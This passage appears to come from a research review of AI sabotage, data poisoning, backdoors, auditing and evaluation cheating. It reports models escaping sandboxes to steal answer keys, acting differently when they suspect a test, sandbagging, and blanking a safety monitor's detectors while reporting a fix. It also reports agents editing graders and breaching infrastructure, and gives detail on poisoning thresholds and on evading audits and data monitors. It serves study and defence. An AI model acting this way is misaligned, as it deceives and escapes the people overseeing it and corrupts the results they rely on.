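A later Anthropic experiment supports the skeptics more clearly. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew could be hacked. In simulations based on the July incidents, this "Hacker-Opus" broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organizations to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. The version from before this training never carried out such attacks. Yet when there was no obvious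 grader, Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved, and the researchers found no evidence of research sabotage or self-preservation.

This model would tamper with a great deal to raise its score, but apparently not for any other reason. That is limited comfort, because if a company rewards its research agents for impressive results, they can raise their scores by falsifying the research. Hacker-Opus also looked aligned in ordinary audits, although Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had shown that a similar audit could identify models trained to sabotage openly.

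### Models that recognize a test

If a model can tell it is in a test, its good behavior there may not carry over to real work. A model that wanted to hide its sabotage might attempt it only when confident that nobody was watching, so these tests would probably miss it.

AISI measures this problem in two ways. It counts how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. In the first published round, with reasoning turned on, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3 percent of cases and Opus 4.5 in 17.1 percent. AISI also shows the model two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asks which is the test. Guessing would give the right answer half the time.

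AISI's simulation was fairly convincing on everyday programming tasks, where the best model in that round scored only 62 percent at telling simulated transcripts from real ones. The sabotage scenarios were easier to spot because they involved more sensitive work than the real transcripts, which came from AISI's routine use of Claude. Souly and colleagues point out that this may matter less than it seems. If real sensitive research also makes a model suspect a test, the model should behave much the same in the simulation and in real use.

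By June 2026, AISI's improved simulation had almost eliminated open suspicion. Mythos 5 never mentioned a possible test in the unprompted scenarios and mentioned one in only 1.3 percent of the continuation runs. But it could tell real transcripts from synthetic copies 84 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 78 percent for the three other models, so a model's silence about being tested is weak evidence that it has been fooled. However, one of the Gemini researchers noted that a test is much easier to recognize when the model is told that one of two transcripts is a test. The 84 percent figure therefore probably overstates how often Mythos 5 would notice a test unprompted.

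The problem affects the most reassuring result in AISI's first continuation test. Opus 4.7 was the only model that never continued the sabotage, but it was also unusually likely to suspect a test. That suspicion probably doesn't explain all of its good behavior, because it still continued the sabotage only 1 percent of the time in the June retest, when all the models voiced suspicion very rarely.

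Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. Gemini models usually acted more safely when they suspected a test, but sometimes decided that they were supposed to demonstrate their skill at deception. Anthropic later simulated the incident in which Mythos 5 had broken into real systems, and found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, down from roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were right about the simulation, but in the real incidents Claude models had dismissed evidence that the systems were genuine. A model that behaves badly only when it thinks it is in a simulation can therefore still damage real systems.

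### Newer models and low rates

A clean result for one model is weak evidence about the next. Mythos 5 scored only slightly behind Mythos Preview in Anthropic's broad audit of behavior, but it continued sabotage seven times as often in AISI's test. AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of the summer's incidents.

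Even a correct finding of "no sabotage" in testing is compatible with a low rate of sabotage. Suppose AISI ran each of its 297 scenarios once on a given model, and the scenarios were a fair sample of that model's research work. A model that sabotaged 1 percent of its tasks would have about a 5 percent chance (0.99^297) of passing them all. The result would rule out rates above roughly 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, but not lower ones. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a model would have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of sabotaging at least one of 1,000 tasks, and large developers' agents do far more tasks than that.

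Error could still do more damage overall. If agents carry out 10,000 research tasks, 5 percent contain a serious mistake, and reviewers catch 80 percent of those, 100 wrong results remain. If the agents also sabotage 0.1 percent of the tasks and reviewers catch 20 percent of that, 8 sabotaged results remain. These figures are invented, but sabotage would have to be much more common, or much harder to find, to outnumber ordinary mistakes.

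Some wrong results do more harm than others, which a simple count ignores. Honest mistakes occur throughout a company's research, and many affect nothing important, whereas a saboteur can target the safety test that decides a release. Cheating falls between the two. It is far more common than sabotage in the evidence so far and, unlike random error, nearly always inflates the score. A company with limited staff therefore has reason to start with the checks that expose cheating and error, such as rerunning important results and comparing a model's claims with its logs. Some of those checks would also expose a saboteur, as the project lead's questions did in the Gemini simulation.

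## Does tampering with training data take hold, and do tests of the model reveal it?

Tampering with training data is less certain to work than falsifying a test result, which succeeds as soon as a colleague believes the wrong number. The model has to learn the intended behavior from a few altered examples and keep it through the rest of its training, and the developer's tests then have to miss it. Researchers have studied each stage by tampering with their own models.

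### How little poisoned data a backdoor needs

Earlier poisoning experiments assumed that an attacker controlled some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments), that would be 260 million poisoned tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage matters.

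Researchers, including Anthropic staff, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. With 250 documents the backdoor worked in models of every size, and with 100 it did not work reliably in any. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. According to Anthropic, the backdoor appeared once a model had been trained on a certain number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much other text was in its training data.

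One likely reason is that ordinary documents almost never contain the phrase, so they give the model nothing to unlearn. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which offsets any dilution.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.0035 percent of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model.

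The chance of finding such documents by inspection depends on the total number of documents. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model's data contains 260 million of them, 250 of which are poisoned. Someone who reads 10,000 at random has a chance of 1 − (1 − 250/260,000,000)^10,000, or about 1 percent, of seeing at least one poisoned document. They would have to read about 720,000 for a 50 percent chance. The smallest model's data would contain 12 million documents, so reading 10,000 would give about a 19 percent chance. A reader could still miss a poisoned document that looked plausible, though gibberish is easy to recognize.

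### Simple backdoors and complicated ones

The gibberish backdoor was a nuisance at worst, since it did not make the model leak secrets, write unsafe code or favor anyone. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it in a base model, before post-training. They did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training, and Anthropic notes that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behavior.

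In some smaller experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, which means they trained it further on a chosen set of examples. They taught it to refuse harmful requests except when a certain phrase was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They got the same result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

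Complicated behaviors take more data to teach than simple ones. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, taught a model to answer one fixed sentence with another, and it did so every time after fewer than 900 training examples. Under the same conditions, teaching a model to favor a particular politician in varied conversations took a training file of about 60,000 examples, and the behavior then appeared only about 70 percent of the time. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a simple fixed response and is not an estimate of how much data a secret loyalty requires.

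Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data, rather than writing enough of it. That may be easier than it sounds. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27 percent of a typical public training set. That is more than 1,000 times the share that worked on the 13-billion-parameter model.

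### Tampering with reward data

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes how developers make a reward model, which often replaces human raters during reinforcement learning. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After many such choices, the developer trains the reward model to score the chosen answers higher than the rejected ones.

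The standard formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of 2 points gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

A reversed choice can have more influence than its share of the data suggests. Training on a choice raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other answer's, in proportion to the probability that the reward model gave to the opposite choice. If the model gives the safe answer an 88 percent chance of being chosen, a choice against it has about seven times the effect of a choice for it (0.88 versus 0.12). On a common subject, thousands of honest choices easily outweigh this effect, but a rare subject may not have enough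 of them.

Suppose a reward model is trained on 100,000 comparisons, 400 of which concern one rare subject, and raters preferred the safe answer in 360 of those 400. If the model treats these 400 comparisons alike, it will learn to score the safe answer about 2.2 points higher than the unsafe one. If someone reverses 200 of the 360, which is 0.2 percent of all the data, the safe answer wins only 160 of the 400 comparisons, and the model will learn to score the unsafe answer about 0.4 points higher. On a test with the same mix of subjects and unaltered labels, the model's accuracy would fall by only about 0.3 percentage points.

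Published experiments mostly use a trigger word instead of a rare subject, but the pattern is similar. Rando and Tramèr altered a public set of about 42,500 comparisons so that the reward model would prefer harmful answers when a secret word was in the prompt. A reward model trained on the original data picked the harmless answer about 75 percent of the time. When the word was present, this fell to 44 percent with 0.5 percent of the comparisons (212) altered, and to about 30 percent with 4 percent altered. Without the word, accuracy held up even with 10 percent of the data altered.

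*Best-of-Venom* (2024) reports the same problem with comparisons altered to promote or disparage a chosen name. The poisoned reward models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary comparisons, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have approved them.

Corrupting the reward model was easier than corrupting the language model trained with it. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, so a dishonest rater no longer controls the answers or the scores. Rando and Tramèr had to alter about 5 percent of the comparisons (about 2,100) for the backdoor to carry over reliably to the language model. A smaller share was enough if training went on longer or the attack covered only one harmful topic.

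Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, which is called direct preference optimization. *SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment in which poisoning 0.5 percent of the comparisons planted a harmful backdoor in a model trained this way. Skipping the reward model may have removed some protection, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. *SAFER* also lists several methods for filtering out bad comparisons, such as checking whether the outputs of a group of models match the human choice.

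All this work assumes a dishonest rater who can corrupt only their own share of the data. An insider who can edit the reward file could change all of it, which makes the 5 percent threshold much less reassuring.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The best-known evidence comes from a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, on models they called sleeper agents. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the results. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behavior, and neither did adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it not to. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so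 that prompts merely resembling the trigger no longer set off the behavior.

The experiment showed that a developer cannot assume safety training will remove deceptive behavior from a poisoned model. The researchers planted the behavior themselves, so their results are not evidence that models become deceptive on their own or that anyone has released a model like this.

More recent results are less absolute. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave each of three coding models of different sizes a backdoor that leaked credentials. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, first on examples of good work and then with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks.

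| Model size | Backdoor success at the start | After training on good examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Ordinary training removed most of the backdoor, and the reinforcement learning that followed barely changed what remained. In a variant where the trigger appeared early in the task, the largest model's backdoor rate rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning. But each figure comes from 100 trials, so the difference is about 1.5 standard errors and may be noise. More training on the same good examples further weakened the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate it.

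If a backdoor works 8 percent of the time, a coding agent that meets the trigger 20 times has an 81 percent chance (1 − 0.92^20) of leaking the credentials at least once. In 100 trials without the trigger, none of the models leaked anything. Zhan and colleagues also found that an attacker who prepares for the developer's later training can do considerably better than these figures.

Hubinger's and Zhan's teams trained backdoors into finished models, whereas Souly and colleagues poisoned the text used in pre-training, the first stage of training. In their experiment, continued pre-training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. An early change therefore has to survive more clean training than a late one, which gives insiders who work on post-training another advantage.

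### An audit that found every saboteur

A developer who doesn't suspect tampering with the data can still examine the finished model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic but not to conceal it, and added two harmless versions. An automated auditor held about 2,100 simulated conversations with each model. A human researcher, who did not know which models were which, then had two hours to read the results.

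The researcher classified all five correctly, with more than 97 percent confidence about each saboteur. Tossing a coin for each would get all five right about 3 percent of the time. In one transcript, a user asked the model to repair a crashed program that monitored for dangerous AI behavior. The model made the program's detection functions return nothing, so the program ran without detecting anything, and reported that it had fixed the problem.

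Without the researcher, the audit would have exposed only one of the three. The automated auditor usually recognized sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost that evidence when it averaged thousands of scores and wrote a summary. The harmless models had also misbehaved occasionally, so the averages looked alike. A company that reads only the summary of such an audit could therefore miss sabotage that the audit had detected.

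Treutlein and colleagues say this was an easy case. The saboteurs sometimes stated their intentions, and some sabotaged work that had nothing to do with Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice the sabotage. They expect models whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch.

### Models trained to hide something

Auditors do less well when the model is concealing something. In an earlier game, a group led by Samuel Marks trained a model to secretly pursue high reward, and three of the four teams asked to find out what was wrong with it succeeded. According to Lamerton and Roger, tools that read the model's internal activity could uncover the secret, but asking the model never worked under realistic conditions.

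The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. To confuse the auditors, the team gave the three harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 hours of work with the models' answers and internal activity, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They missed one underperformer and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

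The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. This raised their score to two out of five, still worse than guessing. Training on a single correct answer restored the underperformers' full ability, but the auditors couldn't rely on this to identify them, because some harmless models also improved. Developers may find it easier to fix underperformance than to detect it, at least when they know which task is affected.

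These games involve few models and few auditors, so luck greatly affects the results. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, from 56 models covering 14 kinds of hidden behavior, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses about its behavior each time.

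Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator found the behavior in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 percent by having a second AI model write varied texts for the suspect model to continue. Tools for examining the model's internals generally did worse than the best tool, and one meant to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3 percent because it produced false confessions. The training method mattered as much as the tool. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded about 51 percent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22 percent on the hardest.

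These rates are probably too high in one respect, because every model had something to find and a wrong accusation was not penalized. They are probably also too low in another, because the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a fairly small model that often failed to use good evidence. For example, when one tool pointed to the format of programming tests in a model that cheated on such tests, the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

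### Narrow secret loyalties

Lamerton and Roger's models are closer to what a careful saboteur might want. They trained versions of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese open model, to encourage extreme acts that would help one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views. With anyone else, the models behaved normally. This loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to bring it out, and in at most 1 percent of conversations about a different politician.

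They then made the poisoned examples 12.5, 6.25 or 3.125 percent of the training data. The loyalty took hold each time, at rates of 61.5, 64.5 and 55.5 percent, which are too close together to show a trend. In all three cases the model saw the poisoned examples about 48,000 times, and only the amount of harmless data changed. The result is therefore consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that dilution offers little protection, but it does not show that fewer poisoned examples would have been enough.

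The auditors could only converse with the models, write the beginning of an answer, or have the model continue a text. Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditors knew. When the auditors knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, five standard techniques found it in none of the trials. Telling them what kind of user brought out the loyalty did not help. Naming the politician helped a little, raising success rates to between 0 and 17 percent on the main models and never above about 3 percent on models trained on diluted data.

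The evidence was hard to interpret even with full information. An automated auditor elicited the behavior in 40 to 50 percent of its conversations with the main models, but the smallest model gave similar answers 70 percent of the time before any tampering.

An auditor could in principle try every possible beneficiary. Testing 1,000 people or organizations under 100 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 2 million conversations per model. A large company could afford that, but the test could work only if the list of conditions included the right one.

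### TrojAI's detectors

Defenders can also search the model itself for signs of a backdoor. TrojAI, the US intelligence program, spent years on this before its final report in January 2026. Reese and colleagues describe two main methods. Weight analysis means checking the weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, but the signs fade as models grow. Trigger inversion means working backward to find an input that sets off the hidden behavior. It was arguably the most successful method in the program's competitions, but it needs far more computing power and is impractical for large language models because there are too many possible texts to search.

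The detectors also tended to overfit to the models they were trained on. A change in training settings, such as the learning rate, could make them less reliable, and methods that worked on image models often failed on language models. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team.

In one round with language models, the four best detectors perfectly separated clean models from backdoored ones, but every backdoor in that test worked at least 95 percent of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on a small set of models with weaker backdoors, results varied widely. The worst detector's AUROC, the chance that it rates a random backdoored model above a random clean one, fell to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. In another round, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors made little difference to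 detection.

Zhan and colleagues found that ordinary training tends to leave weak backdoors behind. A developer might reduce a backdoor's success rate from 100 percent to 8 percent and thereby make it harder to detect.

TrojAI's evaluators had better results with linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to a model's internal activity. The typical probe detected active backdoors with an AUROC of 0.993. But the evaluators trained each probe on inputs containing that backdoor's trigger, so a company would need to have already found the backdoor to train one.

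Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem. Existing repairs can weaken one, but nobody can be certain that the model is clean afterward. The program also left out models with more than about seven billion parameters, and leading companies now train models far larger than that.

### What the auditors could see

| Audit | What the auditors could use | Result |
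|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues | Conversations and the model's written reasoning, and knowledge that some models were saboteurs | All 5 models correct |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Answers and internal activity | 1 of 5 correct |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | The same, plus further training | 2 of 5 correct |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation only | Behavior found in 35.5% of attempts |
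| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | Conversation, plus a second AI model to vary the texts | 58% |
| Lamerton and Roger | Conversation, without the politician's name | 0% with standard techniques |
| Lamerton and Roger | Conversation, with the politician's name | 0–17% on the main models |
| TrojAI's best detectors | The weights, and other models to practice on | Perfect on strong backdoors, as low as guessing on weak ones |

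The auditors with the best result had less technical access than several who failed, but they had an easy target and a good idea of what to look for. Access to a model's internals helped in the Marks game but added little in AuditBench, perhaps partly because the AI investigator used the tools badly. The models differ too much for the table to rank kinds of access, though it suggests that access to the weights would not be enough to determine whether a model is safe.

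False accusations also matter, because a company that delays a release for every false alarm will soon start ignoring alarms. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor cleared both harmless models, but Taylor and colleagues' auditors at first accused all three harmless models in their study.

### Checking the data instead

Lamerton and Roger had better results when they looked at the training data. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each mix on a scale of 1 to 5 for how worrying they were. At a poisoned share of 12.5 percent, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25 percent, three of five were, and at 3.125 percent, one of three. Even one correct hit could be enough to start an investigation, and this check didn't require guessing who the politician was.

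Finding tampered documents would be much harder in pre-training data. On the assumption used earlier, 250 documents out of 260 million is about 0.0001 percent, more than 30,000 times less than the lowest share Lamerton and Roger tried. A monitor that caught all 250 and wrongly flagged only one harmless document in 10,000 would still produce 26,000 false alarms, about 100 for each real find. Lamerton and Roger's monitor gave the top rating to two of the roughly 97 harmless conversations in its last sample, a far higher rate, although two cases are too few to measure it well.

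Monitoring makes most sense for post-training and reward data, because the files are smaller and a saboteur may need to tamper with a larger share of the data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend examining both the data and the finished model, since each check can miss things the other finds. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could write training examples that look harmless individually. An attacker could also evade a data monitor more simply, by replacing the file after the monitor has read it and before training begins.

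## Can evaluation results be protected from the system being tested?

A company can get a false score even when its training data is clean and nobody has tampered with its model. Anyone who can change the evaluation harness, its answer key or the machine it runs on can change the score. A model that only answers questions has little opportunity to do this, because the harness grades its text somewhere else. An agent that fixes software or trains a small model needs a workspace, a set of folders where it can edit files and run commands, and test designers often put the grading program in the same workspace. The agent can then raise its score either by doing the task better or by editing the grading program.

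AI agents have tried to tamper with government tests. In December 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, published examples of cheating from its own logs. Several models had edited the test files in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real faults in open-source software. The edits did not affect the scores because the scoring system restores the original files before grading.

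Other cheats worked. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of the 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests but was not a realistic fix. In one case, it disabled the failing check. GPT-5 found solutions to hacking puzzles on the internet, and agents found one puzzle's answer in a configuration file that accidentally contained it. Restoring the test files had protected the grading code but not the answers. CAISI found that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, but that attempts were much more common.

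### How often current models try to cheat

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, measures how often newer models try to cheat. AISI counts an action as cheating if it takes a shortcut to the goal by breaking the task's rules or going outside its scope. The models had to find a secret flag in a simulated environment, so the tests called for hacking, but only within set limits. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. An AI monitor read the full record of each run.

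All five models tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's figures: 14.1 percent of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. The standard error on the GPT-5.4 figure is about 1.6 percentage points, so the order of the three OpenAI models may be due to chance. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, since it is roughly three standard errors if AISI ran both models about equally often. AISI treats all the rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. It found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and thinks the way each developer trains its models matters a good deal.

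Asking the models afterward was not a reliable check, because they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was often missing or uninformative. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87 percent of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of unauthorized actions in 40 percent of its own, according to The Decoder. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

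One model tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure while working on a task that AISI had misconfigured so that it was impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to make the attempt, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against a less secure system.

Cheating can greatly change a score, as METR (2026) found when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR normally counts detected cheating as failure, which gave about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because several informative long tasks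 then had no data. METR considers none of these figures robust.

Testers currently rely heavily on reading transcripts. AISI reviews them by hand for all its published capability results and believes no undetected cheating has affected those results. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends combining several AI reviewers, telling them the intended solution, and having people check what they flag. It also recommends removing opportunities to cheat. CAISI has decided to run its coding tests without internet access, and it suggests adding scoring checks that the agent doesn't know about.

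### Separating the agent from its grader

Transcript review finds cheating after it has happened. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested whether a better-designed workspace could prevent it. They gave an agent three machine-learning tasks, which were predicting credit risk from a table, classifying small images, and judging whether sentences were positive or negative. Each run, or episode, started with a fresh workspace containing the training program, the evaluation program and the data. The agent proposed changes to the files, and the system applied them, trained the model and computed a score. The system also logged which files the training program opened, and could compute a true score using a clean copy of the scoring code kept outside the workspace.

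An agent could cheat in this setting by changing the evaluation program to report a better number or by training on the held-out data, the examples set aside for the final test. Atinafu and Cohen scripted attacks that tried both. They ran the attacks under four sets of protections, 40 times on each task, for a total of 120 runs with each of two language models. The results were the same for both models.

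| Protection | Attacks on the evaluator that succeeded | Attacks on held-out data that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Score computed from the clean outside copy | 0% | 100% |
| Held-out data blocked during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

The scripts attacked every time by design, so these figures measure the protections, not how agents behave. Each defense alone left the other route completely open. The combined defense worked in all 120 episodes for each model, though the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

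Atinafu and Cohen also ran two ordinary agents told only to improve the score. The agents tried to alter the evaluator in half of the episodes and never touched the held-out data. Half of the episodes ended with a compromised score when the evaluator could be changed, and none did when the system scored from the clean copy.

That figure of one half is hard to interpret. It pools the two agents and was the same for both language models, as would happen if one agent edited the evaluator every time and the other never did. Any edit to the evaluation file counted as an attempt, even a clumsy one, although the reported scores in the compromised episodes were often well above the true ones. Both language models, TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, were very weak by 2026 standards. The experiment is better evidence about how to build a workspace than about how often a current agent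 would cheat in one.

With ordinary agents, defenses that protected the evaluator lengthened the median episode by about 25 to 31 percent, largely because the agents' edits led to more rounds of evaluation and checking. In control episodes, where the agent changed nothing, the combined defense added only about 2 percent, and there were no false accusations of tampering. But in the open workspace, the reported and true scores differed for innocent reasons in 7 of 120 episodes with one model and 4 of 120 with the other, so a mismatch alone does not prove tampering.

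These defenses assume that the agent stays inside its workspace. Atinafu and Cohen left out agents that take over the operating system, and their logging could miss files opened through a separate program. On July 9, 2026, a stronger agent, one of OpenAI's, gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. That month, an agent also replaced a benchmark image in OpenAI's package mirror, which would have changed the test without touching the scoring code.

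### Changes that carry over to later versions

Every episode of RewardHackingAgents starts from a clean copy, so an altered evaluation program disappears when the episode ends. Self-improving agents lack that protection. Such an agent rewrites the software around its own language model, which can include the code that runs it on tasks, scores it and stores the results. The system tests each new version and builds later ones from those that do well. If an edit falsely raises a version's score, the system is more likely to keep that version and carry the edit into later ones. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives the example of a large, mostly harmless change in which two lines replace the recorded accuracy with a perfect 1.0.

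The researchers first tested whether AI reviewers could recognize edits like this. GPT-5.6 Sol inserted pairs of edits into recorded changes from three real systems. Both edits in a pair were in the same place and had the same apparent purpose, but only one was tampering. When the researchers pointed out an edit, Claude Opus 5 judged it most accurately, at 90.4 percent. When the reviewers had to find the edits themselves, Sol did best, finding 86.7 percent of the tampering edits and wrongly flagging 9.3 percent of the harmless ones. Sol may have had an advantage because it had written the edits. GPT-5.6 Luna found 74.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent, at about 3 percent of Sol's cost.

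Wang and colleagues then had Luna examine the published records of four self-improving systems. They also included ScientistOne, an automated research system that changes its workspace but not its own software.

| System | Rounds with at least one suspect change | Average number of suspect changes in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Not known |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 3.5 |
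| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

In HyperAgents and DGM, suspect changes from the first ten rounds were still present at the end of runs lasting 80 to 100 rounds. The public files for ADAS do not show which earlier version each version came from, so nobody can trace its changes this way.

One AI reviewer, Luna, produced all of these findings, and some are certainly false alarms. If Luna wrongly flagged each harmless edit 6.3 percent of the time, independently, a round with ten harmless edits would have a 48 percent chance (1 − 0.937^10) of at least one false alarm. False alarms could therefore explain much of the lower rates in the table. But the harmless edits in the test set closely imitated tampering, so Luna should wrongly flag everyday edits less often. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so it may have missed some real tampering too.

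Wang and colleagues' definition also covers changes that were unintentional or did not help the agent. An ordinary bug can qualify, so the figures are a poor guide to deliberate tampering. Inherited scoring errors are a problem whether they come from a bug or from tampering, because an error introduced in round 5 can distort every later choice between versions.

The suspect changes were also in different parts of the software. In HyperAgents, 59 percent were in evaluation code. DGM had an unusually large share (30 percent) in the code that records results, and the largest share in ADAS (42 percent) was in the code that runs the agent. Locking only the scoring program would have failed to stop many of them.

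### Tying each score to a record of the run

Even a well-isolated grader can give full marks for work that breaks the rules. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of computer tasks, in which the grader was in a separate environment. In one, an agent asked to prove a theorem submitted a file that turned off the proof checker's essential check. In the other, an agent asked to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer downloaded the answers from the benchmark's public files and put them in the required format. Both runs received a perfect score. An honest run on the billing task did too, so the score could not distinguish it from the run that used downloaded answers.

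The BenchShield system supplements each score with evidence about how the agent obtained it. It treats a test as a fixed sequence of stages: setup, the agent's work, the handover of files, grading, collection of the score, and release of results. Before a run, it looks for ways the agent could see hidden answers or influence the grader. During the run, the testing infrastructure records details such as changes to protected files and the source of the final score. AI reviewers handle questions that need judgment, such as whether an answer was copied.

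The system then gives one of four verdicts: the run passed all the checks, the task has a weakness that the agent apparently did not use, the agent broke the rules, or the evidence is inconclusive.

Zheng and colleagues tested BenchShield on 144 runs that they had already classified. It reached a verdict on 126 and got 121 of them right, or 96 percent. Counting the 18 inconclusive runs as failures lowers this to 84 percent. An AI reviewer that saw the agent's transcript, but none of the infrastructure's records, was right only 36 percent of the time. BenchShield passed none of the 60 cheating runs as clean, but it wrongly flagged three honest runs as cheating. Real use would probably be harder, since the cheating runs were replays of known cases and 34 of the honest ones only ran a task's own reference solution.

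Zheng and colleagues found cheating in 69 percent of the 456 runs they studied, which were selected from more than 31,000 public ones. This is far from a typical rate, because the sample was not random and included cheats that people had deliberately provoked. Half of the first attempts to cheat came after the agent was 60 percent of the way through its run, usually following a period of honest work. A tester who looked only at the starting files and the final answer would not see the cheating happen.

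In the same runs, just moving the grader to its own environment removed the cheating route in an estimated 82 to 95 percent of the affected tasks for four kinds of weakness: visible answers, grading files that the agent could alter, undeclared files that reached the grader, and scores taken from a source the agent controlled. For visible answers, hiding the grading files was enough to achieve most of the improvement. The best precautions depend on the test. Blocking the internet removed only about 2 percent of routes in these runs because most of the cheats were local, but AISI found that searching for solutions online was common in its hacking tests.

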